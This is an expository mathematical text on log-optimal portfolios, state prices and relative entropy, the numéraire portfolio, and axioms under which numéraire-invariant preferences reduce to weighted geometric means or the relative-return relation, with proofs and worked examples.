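A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Here a sequence converges if, for every fixed positive amount, the probability that it differs from its limit by more than that amount tends to zero. A set is bounded if choosing ℓ large enough makes the probability of receiving more than ℓ arbitrarily small for all its members at once. With finitely many states, this means the payoffs have a common ceiling. With infinitely many, the condition is weaker. For example,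 the payoffs with a mean of at most 1 have no common ceiling, but they form a bounded set because each exceeds ℓ with a probability of at most 1/ℓ.

Dropping any of the conditions can leave an investor without a best choice:

- If the investor may not mix cash and the stock, the set is not convex and neither payoff is at least as good as the other.
- If the share in the stock must be below one half, the set is not closed, and moving closer to one half always helps.
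- If the stock paid (2, 1) and the investor could borrow cash without limit, the available payoffs would include (1 + n, 1) for every n. The set would be unbounded, and each payoff would be worse than the next.

Kardaras calls sets that meet all three conditions convexly compact. Žitković introduced the idea in *Convex compactness and its applications* (2007) as a weaker substitute for compactness, the property that usually guarantees that a maximum exists. Many natural sets of random payoffs are convexly compact but not compact.

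The proof works by approximation. One can reduce the problem to a set that contains the sure payoff 1 and, with each payoff, every smaller one. Payoffs in this set that never exceed n have expected logarithms of at most log n, and one of them, gₙ, attains the highest value. By the argument with the small share t, gₙ is at least as good as every other payoff with this bound. The sequence g₁, g₂, … may not converge, but for each n one can choose a mixture of gₙ, gₙ₊₁, and so on, such that the mixtures converge. Each mixture is at least as good as every payoff that never exceeds n, because the payoffs at least as good as a given one form a convex set. This inequality carries over to the limit. The highest expected logarithm in the original set need not be finite.

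A best payoff exists under a slightly weaker condition than closedness. Kardaras (2012), in *Maximality and numéraires in convex sets of nonnegative random variables*, shows that the set only needs to contain those limits that no other limit improves on in every state. He also shows that a wide class of objectives that reward more wealth and favour mixing attain a maximum on such sets. The existence of a best payoff is therefore not a reason to prefer the logarithm to these other objectives.

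### State prices and relative entropy

In the cash-and-stock market one can find the best payoff without any calculus. Let q₁ and q₂ be the prices today of one unit of wealth in the first state only and in the second state only. Cash and the stock each cost 1, so

q₁ + q₂ = 1 and 2q₁ + q₂/2 = 1.

The solution is q₁ = 1/3 and q₂ = 2/3. Dividing each state's probability by its price gives (½)/(1/3) = 1.5 and (½)/(2/3) = 0.75, which are the payoffs of the half-and-half mix.

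This is no coincidence. Let g pay pᵢ/qᵢ in state i, where pᵢ is the probability of the state. For any payoff f,

E[f/g] = p₁f₁q₁/p₁ + p₂f₂q₂/p₂ = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂.

The right-hand side is the price of f. A payoff that costs at most 1 therefore has an expected value of at most 1 in units of g, so the ratio condition is the investor's budget constraint. The best payoff is large in states that are cheap relative to their probability. An example is the first state, in which the stock does well. It has probability 1/2, but a payoff of 1 in that state costs only 1/3.

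The growth rate of this payoff is

E[log g] = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂).

The expression on the right is the relative entropy of the probabilities p with respect to q. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Here it equals ½ log(9/8), the 0.059 found above. An investor who thought the states had probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, the same as their prices, would hold only cash and expect no growth. An investor with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 would hold only the stock. Kelly's race has the same structure when the track keeps no share. The price of receiving one dollar if a horse wins is one divided by that horse's odds, and betting in proportion to the probabilities pays the winning horse's probability divided by its price.

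If there are more states than independent assets, the market does not determine a single set of state prices. Vecer (2026), in *Numeraire Invariance of Entropy-Projected Martingale Measures*, shows that the result survives in a finite market that allows at least one set of strictly positive state prices. Take any such prices q and any portfolio that costs 1 and returns Rᵢ > 0 in state i. Then

E[log R] = E[log(p/q)] + E[log(Rq/p)],

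and the last term is at most E[Rq/p] − 1, which is zero because the portfolio costs 1. Every set of state prices thus puts a ceiling on growth, equal to its relative entropy. Vecer proves that the lowest of these ceilings is attainable, and that the portfolio which attains it again pays probability divided by price.

His example has three states, with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, and two assets, cash and a stock that returns 3/2, 1 or 1/2 in those states. Many sets of state prices are consistent with these assets. Equal prices of 1/3 give a ceiling of about 0.087, which no portfolio reaches. The prices 5/12, 1/6 and 5/12 give the lowest ceiling, about 0.017. Putting 40% of wealth in the stock and the rest in cash gives the corresponding payoff, (6/5, 1, 4/5).

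The formula is also used in statistics. Larsson and colleagues treat evidence against a hypothesis as the payoff of a bet, where the expected payoff is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. When the hypothesis specifies a single distribution, the log-optimal bet pays the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under the alternative divided by their probability under the hypothesis. The probability under the hypothesis takes the place of the state price. The logarithm is the usual choice in this field, but Koning (2026) argues in *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* that it is only a good default. A researcher who needs a fixed level of evidence from one batch of data has reason to maximize something else.

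### The numéraire portfolio

A numéraire is a unit for measuring payoffs. It is usually a currency, but any positive payoff can serve. The half-and-half mix is special because cash, the stock and every combination of them have an expected return of exactly zero when measured in units of the mix, as the last column of the table shows.

Long (1990) named portfolios with this property in *The numeraire portfolio*. He required that the value of any other portfolio, divided by the value of this one, be a martingale, meaning that its expected future value, given what is known now, equals its present value. According to Karatzas and Kardaras, he showed that under some additional assumptions such a portfolio exists exactly when the market offers no arbitrage, meaning no chance of a profit without risk of a loss.

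This property makes the portfolio useful for pricing. Bajeux-Besnainou and Portait (1997), in *The numeraire portfolio*, identify it with the growth-optimal portfolio and use the fact that prices measured in units of it are martingales under the true probabilities. In the example, the right to buy the stock for 1 after the state is known pays (1, 0). Its price is its expected value in units of the mix, ½ · 1/1.5 = 1/3, which agrees with the state price. This method keeps the true probabilities and measures payoffs in units of the mix, whereas the more common method measures them in cash and replaces the true probabilities with the state prices.

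Exact equality requires that the investor can move a little wealth in either direction. Suppose the stock pays (4, 0.8) and the investor cannot borrow. The best choice is then to hold only the stock, and cash has an expected value of 0.75 when measured in units of the stock. The investor would like to hold even less cash but has none left. Karatzas and Kardaras therefore require only that the expected ratio never rise, which is the relative-return relation applied at every moment.

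With this weaker requirement, they prove that a numéraire portfolio can exist even in a market that contains arbitrage. A strategy that is certain to be ahead at a fixed date may lose heavily before then, so an investor with limited credit cannot expand it indefinitely. The market must satisfy the boundedness condition from the existence theorem, applied to the wealth that an investor with one unit of capital can reach. If this condition fails, the investor has no optimal portfolio under the logarithm or any other utility function.

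## Preferences that do not depend on the unit of measurement

The relative-return relation gives the same verdict whichever numéraire one uses. Dividing two payoffs f and g by the same positive payoff h leaves their ratio unchanged in every state,

(f/h)/(g/h) = f/g,

and the relation depends only on this ratio. The expected-log ranking has the same property, because E[log(f/h)] = E[log f] − E[log h] and the amount subtracted is the same for every f. Very few other rankings have it. With finitely many states, a complete and transitive ranking that has it must be an expected-log ranking, provided that it also meets two mild conditions.

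### What the unit may be

A preference relation is numéraire-invariant if, for all positive payoffs f, g and h,

g is at least as good as f exactly when g/h is at least as good as f/h.

Since 1/h is also a positive payoff, multiplying by h instead of dividing gives the same condition. Kardaras explains this condition as requiring that comparisons not depend on the payoffs' units. Suppose that payoffs are in dollars and that a euro will be worth 1 dollar in the first state and 2 dollars in the second. The payoff (4, 1) in dollars is then (4, 0.5) in euros, and a sure 2.25 dollars is (2.25, 1.125) in euros. If the states are equally likely, the geometric means are about 1.41 and 1.59 euros, respectively. The sure dollar amount is uncertain in euros, but it still ranks higher, as it does in dollars.

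Weaker versions of the condition restrict h. If h must be the same constant in every state, the condition covers only changes such as the one from dollars to cents. Economists call preferences with this property homothetic. An intermediate version lets h vary randomly but independently of the payoffs, as when a coin toss unrelated to an investment's performance decides how heavily the government taxes it.

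The condition that preferences not depend on the unit of measurement belongs to a large family of invariance axioms described by Caradonna and Chambers (2024) in *Revealed Invariant Preference*. Each axiom requires that the ranking of two options stay the same when any transformation in a given collection is applied to both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom is also in this family, and its transformations mix both options with a third lottery.

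### Rescaling by a constant

Suppose that a person maximizes the expected value of an increasing utility function u, and that multiplying all amounts by a constant c never changes the ranking. Then u(cx) represents the same preferences over lotteries as u(x). Utility is unique up to a positive linear transformation, so

u(cx) = A(c)u(x) + B(c),

where A(c) is positive and neither A(c) nor B(c) depends on x. Choose the scale so that u(1) = 0. Setting x = 1 gives B(c) = u(c), and the equation becomes

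u(cx) = A(c)u(x) + u(c).

Exchanging c and x leaves the left-hand side as it was, so A(c)u(x) + u(c) = A(x)u(c) + u(x), or

(A(c) − 1)u(x) = (A(x) − 1)u(c).

If A(c) = 1 for every c, then u(cx) = u(c) + u(x). The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are positive multiples of the logarithm.

If A(c) differs from 1 for some c, fixing that c in the last equation and solving for u(x) gives u(x) = K(A(x) − 1) for some constant K. Substituting this into the equation for u(cx) gives A(cx) = A(c)A(x), whose only monotone solutions are the powers A(x) = x^a. The utility function is therefore K(x^a − 1), which ranks payoffs the same way as x^a/a. Exponents above 1 also solve the equation, but they describe people who seek risk. Within expected utility, invariance to the unit of measurement therefore allows only power utility and the logarithm.

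A proof by van Erp and colleagues shows that perceived changes in wealth are logarithmic only if one also assumes that successive changes add up. They consider the perceived change r(x, y) when wealth goes from y to x, and require r(cx, cy) = r(x, y). They also require that the change from z to x depend only on the changes from z to y and from y to x. A zero change must have the value zero, and a loss must have a negative value. The ordinary percentage change, x/y − 1, meets all these conditions too. For example, a fall of 50% followed by another fall of 50% is always a fall of 75%. Their equations therefore establish only that some monotone function of the perceived change is a multiple of log(x/y).

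Differences in utility add up, but a change of unit can multiply all of them by A(c) without altering any choice. Under power utility, this factor is c^a. Bernoulli's comparison of a fortune in ducats with one in half-ducats does not account for this possibility. It supports the logarithm only if a change of unit must leave utility differences unchanged, which is not necessary for choices to stay the same.

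### Rescaling by an independent amount

If h is independent of f, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values:

E[(fh)^a] = E[f^a] · E[h^a].

Multiplying payoffs that are independent of h by h therefore multiplies their expected powers by the same positive number. Under the logarithm, it adds E[log h] to each payoff's expected utility. If these expected values are finite, neither change affects the ranking, so the intermediate condition again leaves both power utility and the logarithm as possibilities.

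Suppose one coin decides whether a person's wealth is 4 or 1, written (4, 1), and a second coin decides whether that wealth is multiplied by 1 or by 4. With square-root utility, (4, 1) and a sure 2.25 both have an expected utility of 1.5 before the multiplication and 2.25 after it, so the person remains indifferent between them.

If multiplying by a constant doesn't change the ranking, the independence axiom implies that multiplying by a random unit doesn't either. Once the second coin has landed, the multiplier is a constant, so the ranking is unaffected. Under the axiom, a preference that will hold however the coin lands should also hold before it lands.

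### Rescaling by any positive payoff

The result changes when the value of the unit varies with the same states as the payoffs. The earlier example compared (4, 1) with a sure 2.25, using two equally likely states and square-root utility. Multiplying both payoffs by (1, 4) gives (4, 4) and (2.25, 9). Their expected square roots are 2 and 2.25, so the payoff that began as a sure amount is now better. Multiplying the original payoffs by (4, 1) instead gives (16, 1) and (9, 2.25). Their expected square roots are 2.5 and 2.25, so the payoff that began as (4, 1) is better.

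The table gives certainty equivalents for this and three other utility functions. Each cell lists the number for (4, 1) first, then the one for the sure 2.25.

| Utility | Original payoffs | Both multiplied by (1, 4) | Both multiplied by (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2.5 and 2.25 | 4 and 5.63 | 8.5 and 5.63 |
| √x | 2.25 and 2.25 | 4 and 5.06 | 6.25 and 5.06 |
| log x | 2 and 2.25 | 4 and 4.5 | 4 and 4.5 |
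| −1/x | 1.6 and 2.25 | 4 and 3.6 | 1.88 and 3.6 |

Only the logarithm keeps the same ranking throughout. Its two certainty equivalents even stay in the same proportion, 8 to 9.

To see why, write out the score of fh under power utility. Apart from the factor 1/a, it is

p₁h₁^a f₁^a + … + pₙhₙ^a fₙ^a.

The rescaling has the same effect as changing the probability weights from pᵢ to pᵢhᵢ^a. With h = (1, 4), square-root utility doubles the second state's weight relative to the first, while utility −1/x cuts it to a quarter. If a is not zero, a suitable h shifts almost all the weight to a chosen state, so it can reverse the ranking of any two payoffs where each is higher than the other in some state. If a is zero, hᵢ^a is 1 in every state and the weights do not change.

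In the two-period bet described earlier, doubling wealth after a loss likewise multiplies every payoff by (1, 2), which is why it changed the square-root investor's best stake but not the logarithmic investor's.

### Geometric means without expected utility

Invariance to arbitrary rescaling can replace the assumption of expected utility. Suppose a person treats two states alike, and so is indifferent between (a, b) and (b, a). Let c be the sure amount that is as good as either.

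Since (a, b) is as good as (c, c), multiplying both by (b, a) shows that (ab, ab) is as good as (bc, ac). Since (b, a) is as good as (c, c), multiplying both by c shows that (bc, ac) is as good as (c², c²). By transitivity, a sure ab is as good as a sure c². If more money is better, then

c = √(ab).

The sure equivalent of (4, 1) must therefore be 2. A person who valued (4, 1) at 2.25 would have to consider a sure 4 as good as a sure 5.06.

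The general theorem covers any finite number n of states and does not assume that the person treats any of them alike. It makes four assumptions about preferences over positive payoffs:

- The preference relation is complete and transitive.
- It is monotone: a payoff improves if it rises in some state and falls in none.
- It is continuous: if payoffs at least as good as g converge to f, then f is at least as good as g, and likewise for payoffs no better than g.
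- It is numéraire-invariant.

Then there are positive weights w₁, …, wₙ, adding up to 1, such that the person ranks each payoff x = (x₁, …, xₙ) by the weighted geometric mean

x₁^w₁ · x₂^w₂ · … · xₙ^wₙ.

Caradonna and Chambers credit the result to Walter Trockel, who published it in *Classification of Budget-Invariant Monotonic Preferences* (1989). It comes from consumer theory, where xᵢ is a quantity of good i instead of an amount of wealth in state i. A consumer with these preferences, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, spends the fixed share wᵢ of the budget on good i, whatever the prices. Similarly, Kelly's gambler bets a fixed share of wealth on each horse, whatever the odds, when the track keeps none of the money bet.

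Trockel relied on a theorem of Blackwell and Girshick about linear utility, but there is a short direct proof. It starts by replacing each amount xᵢ with its logarithm yᵢ = log xᵢ. Positive payoffs then correspond to all the points of n-dimensional space, and multiplying two payoffs by h corresponds to adding the same vector to both points. The ranking of points is therefore invariant to translation, meaning that y is at least as good as z exactly when y + t is at least as good as z + t, for every vector t.

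Setting t = −z shows that y is at least as good as z exactly when y − z is at least as good as the origin. So the set G of points at least as good as the origin determines the whole ranking. This set has the following properties.

1. The sum of two points in G is in G. If y and z are in G, then y + z is at least as good as z, and z is at least as good as the origin.
2. Half of a point in G is in G. If y/2 were strictly worse than the origin, adding y/2 to both would make y strictly worse than y/2. Then y would be strictly worse than the origin too.
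3. Every positive multiple of a point in G is in G. Adding and halving give all multiples by fractions such as 3/8, and continuity gives the rest.

So G is a closed convex cone, a set that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members along with their limits. It is not the whole space, because by monotonicity (−1, …, −1) is worse than the origin. Such a cone lies on one side of some plane through the origin, which means that there is a nonzero vector w with

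w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ ≥ 0

for every y in G. Completeness fills in the rest of that side. If the sum is strictly positive for some y outside G, then y is strictly worse than the origin, and by translation −y is strictly better. But then −y belongs to G, although its sum is negative, which is impossible. Points for which the sum is exactly zero are limits of points for which it is positive, so they belong to G as well.

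It follows that y is at least as good as z exactly when w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ ≥ w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ. Monotonicity makes every weight positive, and dividing the weights by their sum makes them add up to 1. Taking exponentials of both sides then turns each weighted sum into a weighted geometric mean.

With two states, one judgment determines the ranking. Someone who considers (4, 1) as good as a sure 2 puts a weight of 1/2 on the first state, and someone who considers it as good as a sure 2.83 puts a weight of 3/4 on that state. With n states, n − 1 judgments of this kind are enough.

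### Testing and weakening the assumptions

Caradonna and Chambers show how to test whether a person's observed choices fit such a preference. The test is simple here because rescaling by one payoff and then another gives the same result in either order. The choices are consistent with some complete, transitive and numéraire-invariant preference exactly when the choices and all their rescaled versions together contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Square-root utility fails this test on two choices from the table, where the person picks (2.25, 9) over (4, 4) and (16, 1) over (9, 2.25). Dividing the first pair by (1, 4) ranks a sure 2.25 above (4, 1), but dividing the second pair by (4, 1) ranks it below.

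The theorem fails without continuity. A person might rank payoffs by the amount in the first state and look at the second state only to break ties. This lexicographic ranking is complete, transitive, monotone and numéraire-invariant, but no weights represent it. It violates continuity because (1 + 1/k, 1) ranks above (1, 2) for every positive integer k, but the limit, (1, 1), ranks below it. Caradonna and Chambers give the corresponding example for rankings invariant to addition.

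Completeness and transitivity can be derived from much weaker assumptions. In *Continuous Linear Representability of Binary Relations*, Neuefeind and Trockel start from a translation-invariant relation that need not compare every pair and might contain cycles. They assume that some pair is strictly ranked, and that replacing either member of such a pair with something equally good preserves the strict preference. They also assume that, for at least one option x, the options that x is at least as good as form a closed set and the options strictly worse than x form an open set. A set is open if a small enough change to any member leaves it in the set. From these assumptions they derive completeness, transitivity and a linear representation, and note that the result carries over to positive payoffs and Cobb–Douglas preferences.

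The relative-return relation is numéraire-invariant but neither complete nor transitive, so it must break one of these conditions. It breaks the last one, the assumption about open sets. In the cash-and-stock market, cash is strictly worse than the half-and-half mix, but adding even a cent to the cash leaves the pair unranked. This is because the expected value of cash in units of the mix is exactly 1, and any addition pushes it above 1. The other conditions therefore allow a relation to leave many pairs unranked, and adding this seemingly technical assumption forces it to rank them all.

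### Where the probabilities come from

The weights in the theorem are positive and add up to 1, so they work exactly like probabilities, and the person ranks payoffs by the expected logarithm calculated with them. The theorem is stated without probabilities, and its proof does not use the independence axiom. Kardaras's axioms also yield a probability, without assuming completeness.

The weights need not equal the probabilities of the states, even when those probabilities are known. Two equally likely states receive equal weights only if the person is indifferent between (4, 1) and (1, 4). Someone who values money more in the first state would prefer (4, 1), and the first state would then have the larger weight.

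The proof does not need to assume independence because numéraire invariance already implies a version of it. Suppose that two payoffs are equal in some state. Multiplying both by a payoff that equals 1 in every other state can change their shared amount to any other positive amount, and by numéraire invariance this does not change the ranking. The ranking therefore cannot depend on the shared amount.

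This also exposes the axiom to a well-known objection to independence. In Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Suppose a person with these preferences ends up with 100 after winning and 1 after losing. With the outcomes listed in the order red, black, yellow, the person prefers (100, 1, 1) to (1, 100, 1). Multiplying both by (1, 1, 100) gives (100, 1, 100) and (1, 100, 100), but the person prefers the second of these.

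Faro (2013), in *Cobb-Douglas preferences under uncertainty*, extends Trockel's theorem to general state spaces and shows that Ellsberg's pattern of choices violates the axiom, which he calls strong homotheticity. His main result weakens the conditions to allow an aversion to unknown probabilities. A person who meets the weaker conditions judges each payoff by its lowest expected logarithm over a set of probability distributions.

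### Is a change of unit only a change of labels?

The usual argument for the axiom is that units are a convention. An investor has the same wealth whether she keeps her accounts in dollars, euros or shares of an index fund. It would be strange if the choice of unit decided which investment was better.

Vecer shows that this can matter in practice. When many sets of state prices fit the prices of the traded assets, a dealer pricing a new contract needs a rule for choosing one. One rule minimizes the relative entropy of the probabilities with respect to the state prices, which corresponds to logarithmic utility. A common alternative minimizes the relative entropy of the state prices with respect to the probabilities, which corresponds to exponential utility, −e^(−γx) with γ > 0.

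In the three-state market described earlier, a stock returns 3/2, 1 or 1/2. The logarithmic rule prices a contract that pays one dollar if the stock ends where it began at 16.7 cents, whether the dealer calculates in cash or in shares. The exponential rule gives 17.0 cents in cash and 17.4 cents in shares, after conversion back to cash. Two dealers using the exponential rule could therefore agree on every probability and every market price but quote different prices for the contract, because one calculates in cash and the other in shares. Vecer proves that, in a broad class of smooth rules of this type, only the logarithmic one selects consistent state prices in every finite market and every unit.

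A person whose preferences violate numéraire invariance isn't necessarily confused about units. Someone who maximizes the expected square root of dollar wealth and receives a statement in euros can convert the figures to dollars and choose as before. The formula then includes the exchange rate, but the choice between the actual payoffs doesn't change. Relabelling requires only that this choice stay the same, and every preference relation can meet that requirement.

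The axiom also requires the choice between (4, 1) and a sure 2.25 to match the choice between (4, 4) and (2.25, 9), with all amounts in dollars. These are four different payoffs, and much more is at stake in the second state in the second pair. That difference can reasonably lead someone to choose the first option in one pair and the second option in the other.

The axiom follows from relabelling only if we also assume that a person should apply the same formula to the numbers whatever the unit. This is a substantial assumption even when the unit changes by a constant factor. It implies that someone a hundred times as rich takes the same risks in proportion to wealth, which is doubtful for a person with fixed needs or a side income.

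The assumption is stronger when the value of the unit varies with the state. Let h be the price level, so that f/h is what the payoff f will buy. If prices double, an extra dollar buys half as much. The person can also afford only half as much in total, so each additional purchase is worth more to them, and under logarithmic utility it is worth exactly twice as much. The two effects cancel, so a person with logarithmic utility over purchases can rank dollar payoffs without knowing anything about inflation.

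Suppose a person has utility −1/x, where x is the quantity of goods their money buys. If prices double, the same money buys half as much, so each additional unit of goods is worth four times as much to them and each extra dollar twice as much. They would therefore give up some money in low-price states to have more in high-price ones. Numéraire invariance rules out this ordinary wish for protection against inflation. For most people, one unit matters more than others because the goods they buy are priced in a particular currency.

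Being invariant to some transformation of the outcomes is also not enough to justify a utility function, since every continuous and strictly monotonic utility function has this property, according to *Invariant Utility Functions and Certain Equivalent Transformations*. With square-root utility, replacing each amount x by (√x + 1)² adds 1 to every score and preserves every ranking, but nobody would adopt the square root for this reason. The logarithm's invariance to multiplying every payoff by h is a better reason to adopt it only if that multiplication leaves out nothing the person cares about.

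Vecer accepts both sides of this argument for different purposes. A rule meant to give a market one consistent set of prices should not depend on the accounting unit. But if a person's utility is defined over a particular currency or asset, its dependence on that unit is part of the preference. It is therefore reasonable to require numéraire invariance of a pricing convention shared by dealers who keep their accounts in different units. For a retiree whose bills are all in dollars, numéraire invariance is a strong assumption about attitudes to risk, and the fact that units are arbitrary does not justify it.

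## The axioms, and how choices reveal a probability

The theorem about weighted geometric means applies only to a person who ranks every pair of payoffs. Kardaras does not assume this, or transitivity or continuity. He keeps numéraire invariance and adds one condition on mixtures of payoffs and one on choice from a budget. The preference must then be the relative-return relation under exactly one probability, which an observer can work out from a single purchase.

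### The four axioms

Given positive state prices q₁, …, qₙ, each the price today of one unit of wealth in one state only, the full budget set contains every payoff f that costs at most 1:

q₁f₁ + … + qₙfₙ ≤ 1.

The payoffs may be zero in some states but never negative. With two states, the set is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1/q₁, 0) and (0, 1/q₂). The set is full, meaning the person can buy wealth in each state separately, in any amount the budget allows.

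Kardaras calls these sets full simplices and shows how to recognise one without knowing any prices. Such a set is closed, contains every payoff smaller than one of its members, and includes a payoff that is positive in every state. The members that no other member improves on form its outer face, which is convex. Every other member is a scaled-down version of one on the outer face.

The axioms apply to all payoffs that are never negative, and 0/0 counts as 1.

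- **A1, numéraire invariance.** g is at least as good as f exactly when g is positive wherever f is and a sure 1 is at least as good as f/g.
- **A2, more is better.** If f is at most 1 in every state, a sure 1 is at least as good as f. If f is also below 1 in some state, the sure 1 is strictly better.
- **A3, convexity.** If a sure 1 is at least as good as f and at least as good as f′, it is at least as good as every mixture of the two.
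- **A4, a best choice.** At least one full budget set contains a payoff that is at least as good as every other payoff in the set.

Kardaras proves that if a preference relation satisfies these axioms, there is exactly one probability P, positive in every state, such that

g is at least as good as f exactly when E_P[f/g] ≤ 1.

Conversely, every relation of this form satisfies the four axioms.

A2 and A3 involve only comparisons with a sure 1, because A1 reduces every other comparison to one of these. The set C of payoffs no better than a sure 1 therefore determines the whole preference. Risk aversion follows from the axioms, although none of them is about risk. A payoff f divided by its mean has a mean of 1, so receiving the mean of f for certain is always at least as good as receiving f.

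### From one purchase to a probability

The proof is short when there are finitely many states. By A4, there are state prices q₁, …, qₙ at which the person has a best affordable payoff g. Some affordable payoff is positive in every state, and by A1, g can be at least as good as that payoff only if g is also positive in every state. The payoff g also uses the whole budget of 1, since otherwise the person could afford a slightly larger multiple of g, which would be strictly better by A1 and A2.

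Now let

pᵢ = qᵢgᵢ,

which is the share of the budget that the person spends on state i. These shares are positive and add up to 1, so they form a probability. It remains to show that C contains exactly the payoffs whose mean under this probability is at most 1.

Suppose that x has such a mean. The payoff xg, which pays xᵢgᵢ in state i, costs

q₁x₁g₁ + … + qₙxₙgₙ = p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ ≤ 1.

The person could have bought xg, so g is at least as good as xg. Dividing both by g shows that a sure 1 is at least as good as x.

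Suppose instead that x has a mean m above 1 and is nevertheless no better than a sure 1. Take a share ε so small that εx is at most 1 in every state, and let

z = (1 + ε(m − 1) − εx)/(1 − ε).

The payoff z is never negative and its mean is 1, so it is no better than a sure 1 either. A mixture with share ε in x and the rest in z pays 1 + ε(m − 1) in every state. By A3 the mixture is no better than a sure 1, but it pays a sure amount above 1, which is strictly better by A1 and A2. So C contains no such x.

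Applying this result to f/g for any two payoffs f and g gives the ratio condition. The probability is unique because any other would give some state i a higher probability than pᵢ. A payoff of 1/pᵢ in that state and nothing elsewhere has a mean of 1 under the first probability and more than 1 under the second, so it would belong to C under only one of them.

Suppose wealth in either of two states costs 0.5 per unit and a person's best choice is (1.2, 0.8). The person spends 0.6 on the first state and 0.4 on the second, which reveals probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

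Suppose the same person says that (1.5, 0.5), whose mean is 1.1, is no better than a sure 1. The purchase already shows that (0.6, 1.6), whose mean is 1, is no better than a sure 1, because multiplying it by (1.2, 0.8) gives (0.72, 1.28), which the person could have bought but did not. Half of each payoff adds up to 1.05 in both states, so the person would have to consider a sure 1.05 no better than a sure 1.

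One purchase also determines what the person buys at all other prices. Dividing a full budget set by a positive payoff produces another full budget set, and the right choice of payoff gives any list of prices. By A1, the best choice at prices q₁′, …, qₙ′ pays pᵢ/qᵢ′ in state i, so the person spends the share pᵢ of the budget on state i whatever the prices. In the cash-and-stock market, where the state prices are 1/3 and 2/3, the person who bought (1.2, 0.8) would buy (1.8, 0.6) by putting 80% of wealth in the stock. A person whose spending shares differed between two full budget sets would violate the axioms.

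### Reading beliefs from bets

When the track keeps no share of the money, the gambler in Kelly's race bets a fraction of wealth on each horse equal to the probability the gambler assigns to its winning. An observer can therefore read those probabilities from the betting slips without knowing the odds.

If the track keeps a share, the fractions of wealth bet no longer equal the probabilities. In the three-horse race described earlier, the probabilities were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, but the gambler bet about 37% of wealth on the first horse, 23% on the second and nothing on the third, and kept 40% in cash. An observer who knows the odds can still use Kelly's formula to recover the probability of each horse the gambler bet on, by adding to the bet the cash held back divided by the return on a winning one-dollar bet. For the first horse, this gives 0.37 + 0.40/3, or about 0.5. The third horse must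 have the remaining 0.1. If the gambler had left several horses without a bet, the observer would learn only their combined probability.

Trading restrictions hide beliefs in a similar way. An investor who cannot borrow and holds only the stock in the cash-and-stock market reveals only that their probability for the first state is at least 2/3. This is why A4 refers to full budget sets.

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) shows that when many such bettors trade with one another, the price of a contract that pays 1 if an event occurs is the average of their probabilities, weighted by their wealth. To see why, suppose the bettors' total wealth is 1. Since they only bet against each other, they still own 1 in total if the event occurs, so together they hold one contract. Each bettor spends a share of their wealth equal to their probability of the event on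 this contract, and these amounts add up to its price.

For example, suppose one bettor has three quarters of the wealth and assigns the event a probability of 0.6, while the other has the remaining quarter and assigns it 0.2. The price is 0.75 · 0.6 + 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.5. At this price, the first bettor stakes 20% of their wealth on the event and the second stakes 60% of theirs against it. Each stake is 15% of the total wealth, so the bets balance. An observer can work out each bettor's probability from the price and that bettor's stake, but not from the price alone.

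### Infinitely many states

When there are infinitely many states, such as all possible future prices of a stock, a single state may have no price or probability of its own. Prices are instead assigned to events, which are sets of states, and each full budget set has a measure that prices every payoff. The revealed probability of an event is the price of receiving g if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. A payoff of 1 in every state may have an infinite price, as long as some payoff that is positive in every state has a finite one.

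The proof needs one change if x has no upper limit, because then no positive share ε keeps εx below 1 in every state. One can cap x at a level high enough to leave its mean above 1, and construct z from the capped payoff. Mixing z with the original x then gives at least 1 + ε(m − 1) in every state, where m is the mean of the capped payoff, and the contradiction follows as before. Kardaras reaches this conclusion with a longer proof, which uses the affordable payoff closest to a supposed counterexample.

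A4 matters more here than with finitely many states. The proof of the geometric-mean theorem took its weights from a plane with the whole set G on one side, and such a plane corresponds to a continuous linear function of payoffs. Kardaras (2010), in *A Structural Characterization of Numéraires of Convex Sets of Nonnegative Random Variables*, points out that the only such function is zero when every event of positive probability can be split into less likely ones. Even expected value is not continuous. A payoff of n with probability 1/n, and nothing otherwise, converges to zero as n grows, because the probability of receiving anything goes to zero, but its mean remains 1. A4 avoids the problem by starting from a budget set that already has prices, and the person's choice turns those prices into probabilities.

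In the same article, Kardaras gives an example of a choice from a restricted set that fits no probability at all. An asset returns ξ per unit, where ξ is always positive but may be as close to zero or as large as one likes. An investor with 1 in cash chooses a number γ between 0 and 1 and receives

1 − γ + (γ + √γ)ξ.

With γ = 0.0001, the investor gives up 0.0001 and gets 0.0101ξ in return. The return per unit given up grows without limit as γ shrinks, so under every probability some small investment has a positive expected return in units of cash. Keeping only cash is therefore not the best choice under any probability. Yet no alternative is at least as good as cash in every state, because ξ may be tiny. This cannot happen with finitely many states, where a positive payoff that no other member of a convex set improves on is best under some probability, though that probability may give some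 states no weight.

### What each axiom contributes

None of the axioms follows from the other three. For each one, there is a relation that violates it but satisfies the others, even when there are only two equally likely states.

Ranking payoffs by their expected value violates only A1, which requires dividing one payoff by the other in each state. Expected value instead compares payoffs such as (4, 1) and a sure 2.25 by subtracting their means. It satisfies the other axioms because more money raises the mean, a mixture of payoffs with means of at most 1 also has a mean of at most 1, and if the prices are equal to the probabilities, every payoff that uses up the budget is a best choice. This ranking has the same set C as the relative-return relation, so the two agree on which payoffs are no better than a sure 1, but they can disagree about which are at least as good as a sure 1. For example,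 expected value ranks (2, 1/2), whose mean is 1.25, above a sure 1, while the relative-return relation leaves this pair unranked.

One relation that violates only A2 ranks payoffs by the states in which they are positive and ignores the amounts. Under it, g is at least as good as f whenever g is positive in every state where f is. The other axioms hold because dividing by a positive payoff leaves the ranking unchanged, C contains every payoff, and any positive payoff is a best choice. A2 fails because a sure 1/2 is as good as a sure 1.

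The expected-log ranking of positive payoffs violates only A3. The payoffs (2, 1/2) and (1/2, 2) each tie with a sure 1, but their average is a sure 1.25. The best choice from a full budget set is still the same as under the relative-return relation.

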